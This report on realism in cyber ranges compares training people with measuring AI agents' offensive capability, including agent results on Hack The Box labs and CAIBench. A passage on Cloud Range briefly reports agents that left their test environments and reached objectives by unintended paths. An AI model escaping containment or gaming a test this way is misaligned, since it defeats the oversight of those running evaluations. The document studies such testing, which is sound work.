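# Realism in Cyber Ranges: Training People and Measuring AI Agents

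## Cyber ranges and what it means for one to be realistic

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or simulated computers where people can practise or test attacks and defences without harming working systems. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an interactive, simulated representation of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet. The simulated internet carries artificial traffic and, if a customer needs them, copies of web pages and email. Students use ranges to prepare for professional examinations, and companies use them to test new procedures before using them on the real network.

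The first publicly reported range was the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range, according to *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020), though unpublicised ranges for cyber-warfare training existed before it. Businesses and universities followed. Of the 44 ranges in that review, the largest share (31%) served education and research. More recently, researchers have begun using ranges to test how far an AI agent can carry an intrusion. Some tests in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, give an agent a foothold, meaning control of one machine or account inside a network, and measure whether it can extend that control to others.

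A training range is used to teach or exercise people, and a measurement range is used to find out what an AI agent can do. "Training" here always means training people, not the process that produces an AI model, which this report does not cover.

### Types of range and the parties to an exercise

NIST's longer guide sorts ranges into four types by what they run on. *A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (Orbinato, 2021) and *ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) both summarise the scheme.

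A simulation range consists of virtual machines, which are whole computers imitated in software. CyRIS, an open-source tool that Lupinacci and colleagues worked with, creates ranges of this kind from a text file in which an instructor lists the machines and networks. A simulation range is quick to rebuild, but its machines come from standard templates and may match the target organisation only loosely. An overlay range runs on top of a real network. Orbinato's example is GENI, which the US National Science Foundation sponsors. An overlay range has higher fidelity than a simulation range, but its hardware costs more and an exercise is more likely to damage the underlying network. An emulation range, such as the National Cyber Range, is built from dedicated physical equipment and filled with generated traffic. A hybrid range combines features of the other types, and Orbinato's example is the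 Virginia Cyber Range.

These labels are a weaker guide to realism than they seem, partly because writers disagree about what a simulation is. Ukwandu and colleagues use the word for systems that consist entirely of software models, such as the academic system SECUSIM. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) similarly describes a simulation as capturing only selected properties of what it represents. An attacker would notice the difference between a software model, where an attack can have only the effects a programmer provided for, and a virtual machine, which runs an actual operating system with all its flaws, including ones the range's builders don't know about.

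Exercises for people divide participants into colour-coded teams. In Orbinato's account, the red team attacks, the blue team defends, and the white team designs the scenario (the storyline, roles, goals and planned events), organises the exercise and sets the rules of engagement. Large exercises can have more teams, and the NATO range in the review by Ukwandu and colleagues supports five. Staffing all these roles is expensive, and Orbinato proposed software that would play the attacker or the defender so that small groups could still train. On a measurement range, an AI agent takes the attacker's place. The defender may be a person, a program or another agent, and some ranges have no defender.

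### What an AI agent is on a range

The term "agent" has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. For a test on a range, an agent can be treated as a model, the software that lets it run commands, and a budget.

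The model takes in and produces text, and cannot operate a computer by itself. The software around it sends the model a description of the goal, extracts a command from the reply, runs that command on a machine in the range, adds the output to a record of the session, and sends the record back to the model for the next step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software and the tools it connects "scaffolding"; "harness" is also common. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the harness is part of what a test measures, since a restrictive one can lower a capable model's score.

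The budget is the limit on what the agent may use in one attempt. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, covers limits on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A turn is one reply from the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a fragment of a word. When an attempt reaches a limit, it stops and the software scores it as it stands, nearly always as a failure.

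The choice of unit can decide whether an agent succeeds. The model normally receives the whole record again on every turn, so each turn uses up more of a limit on total tokens than the last. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, by turn 31 the model has processed roughly 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 496,000 tokens, and a limit of 500,000 ends the attempt on the next turn. The same limit on output tokens alone would allow at least 500 turns. An agent that has to look through many machines could therefore fail under the total limit and succeed under the output limit.

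### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a range matches what it represents. In their review of the literature on simulators, Roberts and Stanton call it a poorly understood construct that is "notorious for its lack of clear definition", and papers on cyber ranges also define it inconsistently. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* measures fidelity by the average ratio of simulation to emulation. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) reserves the term "high-fidelity" for a platform that models both the messages between control devices and their physical result, such as a change in power output. A range of real office computers with no model of a power plant would score well on the ratio but would not count as high-fidelity under the second definition.

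A more useful division comes from the study of flight simulators. ShadowBox Training's *Thoughts on Training Fidelity* distinguishes physical fidelity (the simulator "looks real"), functional fidelity (it "acts real") and psychological fidelity (it "feels real"). In a cockpit, physical fidelity covers the instrument panel and the view through the canopy. Functional fidelity covers the procedures a pilot must follow and the results of each action, so that a simulated aircraft stalls when a real one would. Psychological fidelity covers the pilot's reaction, such as whether a simulated engine fire causes anything like alarm.

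On a cyber range, physical fidelity means that the login screens, machine names and company logo match the real ones. Functional fidelity means that the firewall blocks the same connections as the real one and that repeated wrong passwords lock the account. Psychological fidelity means that trainees feel the pressure they would feel at work, for example when they have to tell a manager that customer records are being stolen.

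Definitions of psychological fidelity vary. ShadowBox Training treats the realism of decisions and judgments as a separate, cognitive kind of fidelity, whereas *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes psychological fidelity in cognitive terms, saying a task may have it if it demands complex information processing or divided attention. On that reading, a task can be faithful to military operations while looking nothing like them. The paper describes this as acceptable mainly for exploratory research and says research on a specific use is likely to need more physical resemblance.

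### Transfer and validity

Transfer is how much of what a person learns in training carries over to their later work. Researchers measure it by comparing trainees with a control group. *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices* (Stewart, Johnson and Howse, 2008), a review for the US Army, calls transfer positive if pilots who trained in the simulator do better in the aircraft than pilots who did not, and negative if they do worse. It illustrates negative transfer with a town where, from midnight, drivers must stop at green lights and go at red.

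*Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* (Myers et al., 2018) warns that poor fidelity may cause negative transfer with catastrophic results, and mentions the crash of American Airlines Flight 587. Stewart and colleagues consider true negative transfer rare outside the laboratory. Their view is supported by transfer experiments, whereas a single accident has no control group. But their conclusion applies only to validated simulators from credible vendors, and experiments of ordinary size are poorly suited to detecting rare disasters.

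Validity is how far a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. It matters for flight simulators too, because aviation authorities and airlines also use them to test pilots. *Fidelity of simulation and transfer of training* (Gerathewohl, 1969) lists "proficiency determination" among their uses, alongside research and training. A pass in a simulator is valid evidence of flying skill to the extent that those who pass can also fly the aircraft.

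A training device can have validity without producing transfer. Stewart and colleagues describe a trainer for B-52 pilots who were learning to refuel in the air. Its fidelity was high for the early 1980s, with a detailed cockpit, a high-resolution image of the tanker and a moving platform. Pilots trained in it either five or seven times. Their performance in the trainer matched their performance in the air, so instructors could use the scores to identify which pilots could refuel a B-52. But overall transfer was negligible, meaning the sessions did little to improve the pilots' refueling. Robert Nullmeyer, a researcher, then changed the syllabus but not the trainer, so that each pilot continued until he could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without error. Copilots who were qualifying as aircraft commanders afterwards needed 40% fewer flights to reach proficiency. The account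 rests partly on Nullmeyer's own recollection and gives no figure for how closely performance in the trainer matched performance in the air.

Stewart and colleagues conclude that a motion platform can improve a pilot's performance in a helicopter simulator, but they found no evidence that training with motion improves performance in the aircraft. A flying school can therefore do without motion, but an examiner who compares scores from two simulators needs to know which of them moved.

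### A small office network

The same separation appears on a cyber range with just three machines. An office has an internet-facing web server, a file server with a shared folder, and a database of customer records behind a firewall. The firewall lets only the file server reach the database. Somebody in the office has saved an administrator's password in a document in the shared folder.

An attacker begins with a foothold on the web server. From there, the attacker finds the saved password through the shared folder, uses it to take control of the file server, and then moves from the file server to the database. These steps, from foothold to goal, are the attack chain. The organisers have placed a flag, a hidden string, in the database to prove that a participant got there.

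An obstacle is a feature of the network that an attacker must get past or spend effort on, such as the firewall. An affordance is a feature that an attacker can use, such as the saved password or the folder that the web server can open. A feature can be both, as when the firewall rule blocks an attacker on the web server but gives a route to one who controls the file server. Ghanem (2025) gives similar examples in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's measurement ranges. The obstacles include red herrings and firewalls that separate machines, and the affordances include stored credentials and a document that discloses the layout of another part of the network.

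The amount of each can change while the network diagram stays the same. An attacker finds the password at once if the shared folder holds four documents, but has to search for a long time if it holds 40,000 and the network has thirty additional machines that are not on the attack chain (decoy hosts). Both versions have the same functional fidelity in the narrow sense, since the firewall blocks what it should and the password works.

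If the range instead has to prepare the office's own staff for a break-in, the designers will want the alert screen that the staff use at work, telephones that ring and a manager who demands an explanation. A network with only four documents is realistic for these trainees, because they must learn to notice an administrator's login from the web server, which looks the same however long the intruder searched for the password.

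If an AI agent takes the attacker's place on that network and reaches the database, the result shows that it can use a password left in plain view, but not whether it would have found one in a working office. Ghanem makes this objection to many training ranges, which he says have "artificially narrow action spaces". They exist to demonstrate or test a single weakness, and little in them confuses the player about what to do next.

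The version with 40,000 documents and thirty decoy hosts is much closer to the problem a real attacker faces, even if it lacks the alert screen, the telephones and the manager. Trainee defenders would get almost nothing from it, because they could have nothing to see and nobody to answer to for hours.

Ghanem thinks training is probably the largest market for this kind of infrastructure, and that training ranges are often a good starting point for building a range to test agents. Anyone who converts one has to work out which of its realistic features affect an attacker's success, and which features that were safe to omit for training need to be added.

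## How exercises for people decide what to make realistic

Designers of training exercises first decide what trainees should be able to do afterwards, then add realism where it helps them learn to do it. Each realistic feature costs money and takes up some of the trainees' attention, so a missing detail is a fault only if trainees needed it to learn the skill.

Glas, Messmann and Pernul (2024), in *Complex yet attainable?*, defend this view with two principles from instructional design, the study of how to plan effective teaching. Authenticity means that an exercise has the essential characteristics of the work trainees are preparing for. Complexity means that trainees face the difficulty of that work, but only as much as they can handle. Designers may therefore reduce a task to what the learning goals require, as long as it still resembles the real one. The essential characteristics depend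 on the job, so the same attack can call for quite different exercises for different jobs.

### From learning objective to debriefing

The small office described earlier might want its newest analysts to recognise that an administrator's login from the web server is suspicious, and to report it correctly. The login record, the evidence around it and the reporting procedure then have to be realistic. If the exercise is for managers who must decide whether to disconnect the customer database, the login record hardly matters. They need incomplete information and a believable cost of stopping the business. *Cyber Taxi* (Knüpfer, Bierwirth and colleagues, 2021) lists awareness, skill, collaboration, communication and leadership as possible purposes of training, and separates beginners, who need close supervision, from professionals and experts.

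Some training objectives justify copying surface details. For *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) worked with a commercial security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches its customers' networks for attacks. The SOC wanted new analysts to learn its own investigation procedure and alert software as well as general skills, so the range has the same screen that analysts use at work. Other SOCs have different software and procedures, so they would have to adapt the exercise.

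The storyline gives trainees a role and a reason to act. In a 2024 exercise by Glas and colleagues, trainees are responsible for security at a bottling plant. An attacker gets in through an operator's workstation and interferes with the messages between two controllers, making the bottles overflow. The overflow has to be convincing because it helps trainees work out what the attacker has done. The attacker's identity and motives can stay vague, since staff at a real plant would probably not know them either.

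Organisers then plan the events that move the story along, which practitioners call injects. An inject may be a new alert, a customer's complaint or a manager's demand for an explanation. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that links ranges run by different organisations. Designers use the platform's language to describe the network, events, injects and participants' interactions, so that another range can run the same exercise.

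Organisers can also adjust events during the exercise. In the office, they might hold back the manager's call until the analysts have found the login, or bring it forward if the work is too easy. Glas and colleagues automated this in the bottling plant, where each stage of the attack starts when trainees reach the matching point in their tasks. A real intruder would not wait, but without the wait, novices who missed one stage could spend the rest of the session looking at events they could not interpret. The designers kept the order and content of the attack realistic, but not its timing. An exercise in deciding under pressure needs realistic timing above all, and Christou and colleagues list rapid decision-making as a requirement for advanced training.

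Once designers know which events must leave traces and who will look for them, they can choose the network. The bottling plant consists of a simulated tank, pipe and filling module with three controllers. The controllers send records to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects records from many machines and lets analysts search them. Trainees type commands into an imitation command line with simplified help pages.

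The SOC's range is much messier, with two days of real network traffic that include about 300,000 security events and 150 million log entries. Most alerts at a SOC are harmless, and the junior analyst's job is to find the few that aren't, so a small, clean dataset would not have exercised that skill. Even so, the SOC disconnected the range from its live systems and froze the data, which protects its customers' privacy and gives every trainee the same evidence. Designers without a suitable recording can use user emulation, software that imitates employees' everyday activity. Some objectives need no network at all, and the platform of Christou and colleagues also offers tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an incident and decide what they would do.

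Scoring has little to do with realism. In the bottling plant exercise, trainees could earn three points for each task and lost one for every wrong attempt or hint. Glas and colleagues left speed out of the score because competition can encourage hasty work, and they let trainees hide the scoreboard. They warn against treating the score as a measure of learning, since trainees lose points for mistakes even when they learn from them.

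Feedback also needs to be realistic, because trainees need to see what their actions would have done. When they cut off a device, the feedback explains how this affects the plant. The debriefing needs an accurate record so that participants can compare what they believed was happening with what the attacker was doing. Christou and colleagues collect the actions that participants took and reported, their strategies and the hints they used. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, 2017) describes a cycle that runs from preparation to evaluation and then repetition, which lets organisers fix weak parts before the next group arrives.

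Designers may also simplify exercises to save money and work. *Exploring a comprehensive approach to customize cyber exercises* reports that organisers still do most of the planning, running and evaluation of custom exercises by hand, and that the cost limits their practical use. Garg, Boualouache and colleagues add in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution* that expert instructors must script attack storylines manually and then struggle to keep them current. The finished exercise won't show whether a designer left something out to make it easier for trainees or to stay within budget.

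### Scenario elements and rating schemes

Several published taxonomies of ranges and exercises use different names for the elements of a scenario, but most of these elements concern its narrative, domain, educational purpose, game features, or whether it is static or dynamic.

The narrative is the storyline. Knüpfer and colleagues distinguish between exercises built around a central story, exercises built around a problem, and exercises in which participants choose freely among separate challenges. The domain is the kind of organisation or system the scenario imitates, and it determines which technical details trainees will rely on. Trainees in a bank may need to follow a payment, while those in the bottling plant need to see that a false reading leads to an overflow.

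The educational part covers the learning objective, the audience and the amount of supervision. Game features such as points, leaderboards and flags have no counterpart in real security work, and designers add them to keep people trying. Glas and colleagues say the leaderboard in their 2026 exercise is not meant to mirror a security operations center (SOC).

A dynamic scenario changes in response to what participants do, while a static one does not. The SOC's frozen records are static, which makes it possible to prepare a correct answer and an explanation for every question. The bottling plant is dynamic, so trainees can watch an attack develop and see the results of their own actions. Garg and colleagues complain that many exercises remain static. That is a weakness if trainees are learning to contain an intruder, but much less of one if they are learning to read the evidence an intruder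 left behind.

Taxonomies describe a range but do not rate its quality. Checklists from NIST and the European Cyber Security Organisation help buyers see which features a range has, but do not weight them. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical rating for ranges that serve critical infrastructure such as power plants. An evaluator scores a range from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results.

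The weights come from comparing the criteria in pairs, so ten criteria need 45 comparisons. A value of 1 means two criteria are equally important, and 9 means one is extremely more important than the other. The values form a matrix *M*, and the weights are its eigenvector *w* for the largest eigenvalue λ (*Mw* = λ*w*), scaled to sum to 1. A consistency check tests for contradictions, such as rating A above B, B above C and C above A.

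Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that a balanced panel using the rating scheme might give "Realism & Fidelity" the highest weight because realistic conditions are essential for meaningful training. Training effectiveness is a separate criterion, and their illustration gives it only a moderate weight. A range can therefore earn most of its points for realism whether or not anyone learns more from it.

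A simplified example with only these two criteria shows that changing the weights can change which range scores higher overall. Suppose range A scores 0.9 for realism and 0.4 for training effectiveness, while range B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If realism has a weight of 0.7 and training effectiveness 0.3, range A scores 0.75 overall and range B 0.62. If the weights are swapped, range A scores 0.55 and range B 0.78.

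Kampourakis and colleagues got the weights in the published scheme by prompting ChatGPT 5 to play a panel of four experts, including a range architect and a training coordinator. The consistency check can show that the simulated panel's judgments did not contradict each other, but not that real experts would agree with them. It also can't show that realism deserves its weight, which depends on whether people learn more from a more realistic range.

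### Whether more fidelity teaches more

To find out whether more realism improves training, researchers need to train one group on a more realistic simulator and another on a less realistic one, then give both the same test. Comparing simulator training with no training can show only that practice helps.

*The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, a 2012 review by Norman, Dore and Grierson, covers 24 studies that compared high-fidelity and low-fidelity simulators in medical education. The students were learning to interpret heart and lung sounds, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Students who trained on either kind of simulator did better than those with no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic simulators, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%.

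A gap that stays this small across 24 studies is much better evidence that extra realism added little than a single small study that finds no significant difference. The result fits the aviation research described earlier, in which a moving platform improved performance in the simulator without any sign that it improved flying. Neither body of work shows that designers can leave out whatever they like. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra and colleagues, 2014) recommends that medical educators replace the word "fidelity" with two terms, physical resemblance and functional task alignment, and concentrate on the second, which means how well the demands of the simulator match those of the real task. On a cyber range, that would favour a plain screen with the right evidence over an exact copy of the company's login page with the wrong evidence.

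There is less evidence from cyber ranges themselves, and none of the studies by Glas and her co-authors compares a more realistic range with a less realistic one. *Train as you Fight* (Glas, Vielberth and Pernul, 2023) evaluated a single exercise with 50 students. The 2024 study of the bottling plant used some of the same data, so the two studies are not independent.

In the 2024 study, 89 students new to security work took a test before and after the exercise. The share of correct answers rose by 18 to 33 percentage points across the five areas tested. These are large gains for an exercise that took about an hour, but there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the test a second time. Glas and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the teaching principles was responsible.

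In the same study, 48 of the 89 students worked alone from home and 41 worked in small teams in a classroom. Teamwork is closer to how incident responders work. The teams scored 21.5 out of 24 on the practical tasks, against 16.2 for those working alone, but their knowledge improved significantly more in only one of the five areas. Glas and colleagues attribute the higher scores to team members discussing answers before submitting them. The groups also took part in different years and places, so teamwork may not explain the whole gap.

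### A randomised trial of better guidance

The 2026 trial tested a different way to improve an exercise, by changing the teaching and leaving the range alone. The SOC had already used the exercise for about 18 months to train some 30 junior analysts. Trainees investigate an alert about an attempted attack through log4j, a logging library, and complete 16 tasks that follow the SOC's procedure. Glas and colleagues kept the alert screen, data and tasks, and replaced only the learning software that presents the tasks.

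With the original software, trainees read an explanation of what to look for, answered questions and saw a summary of right and wrong answers at the end. They could ask a senior analyst in the room for help. The redesigned software, T1GER, deducted one point for each hint, explained every answer immediately and displayed a leaderboard. Participants using it had nobody to ask about the content.

The participants were students on security courses at a German and a Dutch university. All had attended a 90-minute lecture by a senior analyst a week earlier. They drew lots for which version to use and had 90 minutes to finish. The researchers excluded one of the 157 participants for not completing the final test and 12 for failing an attention check, which left 144.

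| Measure | Redesigned (77 students) | Original (67 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.33 |
| Low mental load, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Finished within 90 minutes | 86% | 69% |
| Average time of those who finished | 65 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Knowledge of the SOC's procedure | 55% | 57% |
| Knowledge of the SIEM | 68% | 69% |
| Knowledge of this attack | 57% | 58% |
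| General skill in investigating alerts | 44% | 54% |

After Glas and colleagues corrected for testing eight outcomes, the differences in motivation, mental load and time remained significant, but the difference in the share of students who finished did not. The time saved is probably larger than the table shows, because the averages exclude the students who ran out of time, 21 with the original software and 11 with the redesign.

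None of the differences in knowledge was significant in the main comparison, and Glas and colleagues describe the outcomes as equivalent. That claim is somewhat too strong, because they had 144 participants and had calculated that they needed 198 to detect a modest effect reliably. The largest gap was in general skills that analysts could apply to other alerts, where the group given the original exercise scored ten points higher. This gap was significant in a further analysis that accounted for education, English and experience, although that model explained very little of the variation. Students took the knowledge test only after the exercise, so the trial did not measure how much either group learned.

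The stronger argument for the redesign is that students reached similar scores in less time and without taking up a senior analyst's afternoon. It is hard to tell which feature was responsible. Students used only about two of the 16 hints on average, and those who used more scored slightly lower on two of the knowledge measures, probably because they were struggling.

Both groups had the same records and screen, so the trial did not directly test fidelity. It showed that an exercise can become quicker and more pleasant with no change to its realism. Like the bottling plant study, it ended with the session, so it could not measure whether people used the skills on the job. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, observes that research on security training typically measures engagement and knowledge retention.

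### Why simplifying is right for teaching

Novices in a complicated exercise often cannot tell which details matter. Glas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainees felt bombarded with information and did not know how to begin, and some became frustrated enough to give up. A fully realistic range can leave novices confused, with little practice in the skill they came to learn.

Designers therefore usually set one intended path, so that everyone practises the same skill and the organisers can prepare an explanation for each mistake. At the SOC the path is also realistic, because junior analysts there follow a largely fixed procedure when they investigate an alert. The learning software tells trainees what kind of information they need next, but they still have to find it in the SOC's real records.

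Hints and help from an instructor keep a small gap in knowledge from stopping the exercise. For example, one hint in T1GER explains that an arrow in a detection rule shows the direction of network traffic. A trainee who doesn't know this can't start analyzing the alert and would learn little from being stuck. An instructor can give the same help and adapt it to the person, but senior analysts at the SOC had noticed that some trainees never asked and others had to wait their turn. Deducting a point for each hint gives trainees a reason to try on their own first. Help can also be realistic, since a new analyst in a SOC can pass a difficult alert to a more experienced colleague.

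Compressed time lets trainees practise the decisions and skip the waiting. An analyst might see one serious attack in months of work, while a class can examine one in an afternoon. This suits trainees who are learning to investigate, but not those who need to learn to stay alert through hours of harmless alerts, which Glas and colleagues describe as one of the hard parts of the job. An exercise for that skill has to keep the dull hours.

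The main objection to all this help is that trainees may come to depend on it. Real incidents rarely come with a list of tasks, and Glas and colleagues say that security work calls for people who can adapt their knowledge to a situation and not just follow a procedure. They therefore withdraw support gradually. In the bottling plant, the instructions become less detailed when a task calls for a skill that trainees have already practised. This is sensible, but the study tested people only during and immediately after the exercise, so it is not known whether they could have managed alone a month later.

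More experienced participants need less simplification because they already know which details to ignore. In large exercises such as NATO's Locked Shields, a live red team tries to avoid detection while the defenders coordinate their response. The organisers want the confusion that they would keep out of a beginner's first session, because the teams are there to practise working through it together.

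## The case for testing AI agents on ranges built for people

A company that has built a network for an exercise, scripted an attack on it and licensed the security software already has most of what it needs to test an AI agent. People have attempted the same exercise, so the company can also compare the agent's results with human results. Range operators make this argument to their customers, and some researchers have acted on it by running agents on commercial ranges.

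SimSpace, a US company whose ranges imitate a customer's own network, makes this argument in an article for security teams. It says its ranges already provide realism and isolation, so the main change is how often scenarios are run. Staff take part in an exercise occasionally, but a tester has to rerun a scenario many times to find an agent's rare failures, and again whenever the model, the prompt or the software changes.

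The argument is strongest for agents that will work as defenders. Suppose the small office described earlier wants to buy an agent to do a new analyst's job. The agent would work from the same alerts and follow the same reporting procedure as the analyst, and a good exercise for analysts includes both. The argument is weaker when the agent plays the attacker, because the designers chose the network's obstacles and opportunities to suit a lesson.

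### What the operators sell

Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice to individuals and companies, launched its AI Range service in December 2025. In the company's announcement, *Hack The Box launches the world’s first AI cyber range*, Ophie (2025) promises thousands of targets on which customers can evaluate agents and people side by side. An edition for large companies followed in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*, a customer connects an agent and assigns it a job, and the service returns a score for that job, a pass or fail for each environment, and a record of changes over time.

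Cloud Range, which runs exercises for security teams, announced its AI Validation Range in February 2026 and launched it in September. The product includes licensed security tools, generated network traffic and a library of automated attacks. In Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI*, chief executive Debbie Gordon is quoted telling customers they could measure agents "side by side with human defenders, using the same scenarios, tools, and pressures". By September, after several incidents in which agents had left their test environments, she was more cautious. In Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders*, she warns that an agent can reach its objective by a path nobody intended, so a successful test does not prove that it is ready for work.

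In October, SimSpace (2025) announced $39 million in new debt and equity and listed agent testing among the uses of its ranges. In February 2026, SimSpace (2026) opened early access to a single platform for training and testing people and for testing AI. A day later it introduced ARIA, an assistant that it says changes a range in response to plain-language requests (SimSpace, 2026). In June it formed a consortium with four other security firms to help companies test AI defences before using them (SimSpace, *Leading Cybersecurity Software Companies Launch AI Proving Grounds Consortium*, 2026).

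All three companies profit if customers accept the argument, since agent testing gives them a second market for products they already sell. The argument could still be right, but neither Hack The Box nor Cloud Range launched its service with evidence that an agent's score on the range predicts how it performs on a customer's network.

A more specific conflict arises when the same range is used to train an agent and to grade it. SimSpace's *Prove Your AI Agents & Human Operators Can Preempt AI-Fueled Adversaries* offers ranges to companies that make agents, for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its earlier attempts scored, and to "prove value to prospective buyers". Hack The Box also sells reinforcement learning on AI Range. Through such training, an agent could raise its score by adapting to the peculiarities of one range without getting better on any other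 network. A buyer shown a high score should therefore ask whether the agent was trained on the same range.

### Two Hack The Box labs

Independent researchers can also rent or borrow these products. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the two simplest Pro Labs, practice networks that Hack The Box sells to people. P.O.O. has two Windows machines and five flags. Dante has 15 machines and 27 flags, and players can reach part of its network only through machines they have already taken over.

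The agent received a starting address but no map of the network. An operator began each session with one message and typed "continue" if the agent stopped to wait for instructions. Sessions on Dante lasted about eight hours.

| Lab | Model | Set-up | Flags | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P.O.O. | Claude Opus 4.5 | One agent | 5 of 5 | 1 h 17 min |
| Dante | alias2-mini | Team of agents | 1 of 27 | 7 h 45 min |
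| Dante | Claude Opus 4.5 | One agent | 8 of 27 | 8 h 24 min |
| Dante | Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent | 14 of 27 | 8 h 03 min |
| Dante | Claude Opus 4.6 | Team of agents | 19 of 27, of which 14 verified | 8 h 16 min |

The agent finished P.O.O. in 77 minutes, so the lab can no longer distinguish strong agents from very strong ones. Dante could still do so in early 2026, when the best verified result was 52% of the flags. However, that session ended after about eight hours, and it is unclear how many more flags the agent would have found with more time.

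The lower scores are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5's score of 8 was the best of ten runs, and eight of the ten ended with one flag or none because the network connection dropped or the software hung, where a person would have reconnected and carried on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not inspect the machines or collect their logs because Hack The Box keeps the labs closed. They also point out that the company has discontinued Battlegrounds, an attack-and-defence service used in earlier research, so nobody can now repeat those experiments.

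They then moved to exercises from CYBER RANGES, a firm that supplies military and government clients and employs three of the paper's co-authors. One exercise imitates a technology company's network. In the better of its two sessions, an agent running on Opus 4.6 took 4 hours 11 minutes to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. A second exercise, with two organisations to break into, took roughly 48 hours over five sessions. The designers had planned these exercises to last 4 to 24 hours.

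In the first exercise, the agent advanced entirely through default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, without exploiting any software flaws. Real intruders do this too, so the route is plausible. But an exercise designer has a reason to leave such passwords in place, since participants who can't get in learn very little, and the result doesn't show how often a real company would have left the same ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that ranges without defenders are less and less of a challenge for strong agents, and they later added AI defenders to some of the networks.

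### Ten ranges in a larger benchmark

Researchers can also collect free practice material. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines five kinds of test, from multiple-choice questions to contests between attacking and defending agents. One kind is cyber ranges, on which GPT-5 scored 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1 each scored 50%, and alias0 scored 30%.

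With only ten ranges, each is worth ten percentage points, and GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a single range. If the ten were a random sample of all the ranges that could have been used, a score of five out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 81% (the exact 95% interval). Sanz-Gómez and colleagues write that alias1 significantly outperformed alias0, but the difference is two ranges, which could easily be chance. Both models come from Alias Robotics, where most of the paper's authors work.

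The ranges are also small. They come from VulnHub, which distributes deliberately vulnerable machines for practice, and from the software-sharing sites GitHub and Docker Hub. In one, the player guesses the password to a WordPress site, gains command-line access and then gets administrator rights. In another, the player analyses recorded network traffic and reverse-engineers a program. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe the category as penetration across several hosts, but they don't list moving from one machine to another among the techniques that any of the ranges requires. A score on these ten is therefore evidence of basic skills, while a score on Dante, which has an inner network, is much better evidence of whether an agent can carry an intrusion further.

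Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rate the difficulty of each task by the people it suits, from high-school beginners to elite specialists. They say nobody has yet established whether scores on these tasks correspond to professional competence, and that finding out would take long-term studies of agents and practitioners.

### What a human score adds

Capturing fourteen flags on the Dante lab would be impressive for an AI agent if most professionals got stuck at ten, but much less so if a competent one could finish the lab in a day. A human baseline, meaning the results of people on the same task, shows which is true. It can also show that the task is solvable. If hundreds of capable people fail, the organisers may have broken something.

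Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give no human results for either lab, so we can't tell whether the 77 minutes was fast or slow. Results from Hack The Box's own players would not be a fair comparison, because the players had an easier task. The platform attaches a hint to each flag, and the researchers withheld these hints from the agents.

Hack The Box has run at least one direct comparison of AI agents and people. According to Ophie, AI teams in an April 2025 contest solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and did about as well on them as 403 human teams. People did far better on the final challenges, which needed several steps, although the announcement gives no figures for these. That gap was measured with the agents of spring 2025. About a year later, an agent completed P.O.O., where a player has to break into one of two machines, gain higher privileges there and use it to take over the other.

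A human baseline also depends on which people the organisers count. Hack The Box ran another contest with the security company HackerOne, on attacking AI systems, and only 43% of those who registered completed even one challenge. An agent that solved exactly one would beat 57% of the people who registered but nobody who had solved any. An employer would want to compare the agent with the professionals it might otherwise hire, and few of them may have entered.

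Competitions often publish the time of the first team to solve each challenge. As a benchmark, this time is precise and already recorded, but it measures the fastest of everyone who entered, so it falls as more teams enter. Suppose solving times are spread evenly between two and ten hours, so the average team needs six. The first of seven teams would finish after three hours on average, and the first of 403 after two hours and one minute, even though the teams are no better. An agent that takes three hours would be twice as fast as the average team but slower than the typical first of 403. Teams may also leave a challenge until late in the contest, in which case the recorded time includes hours when nobody was working on it.

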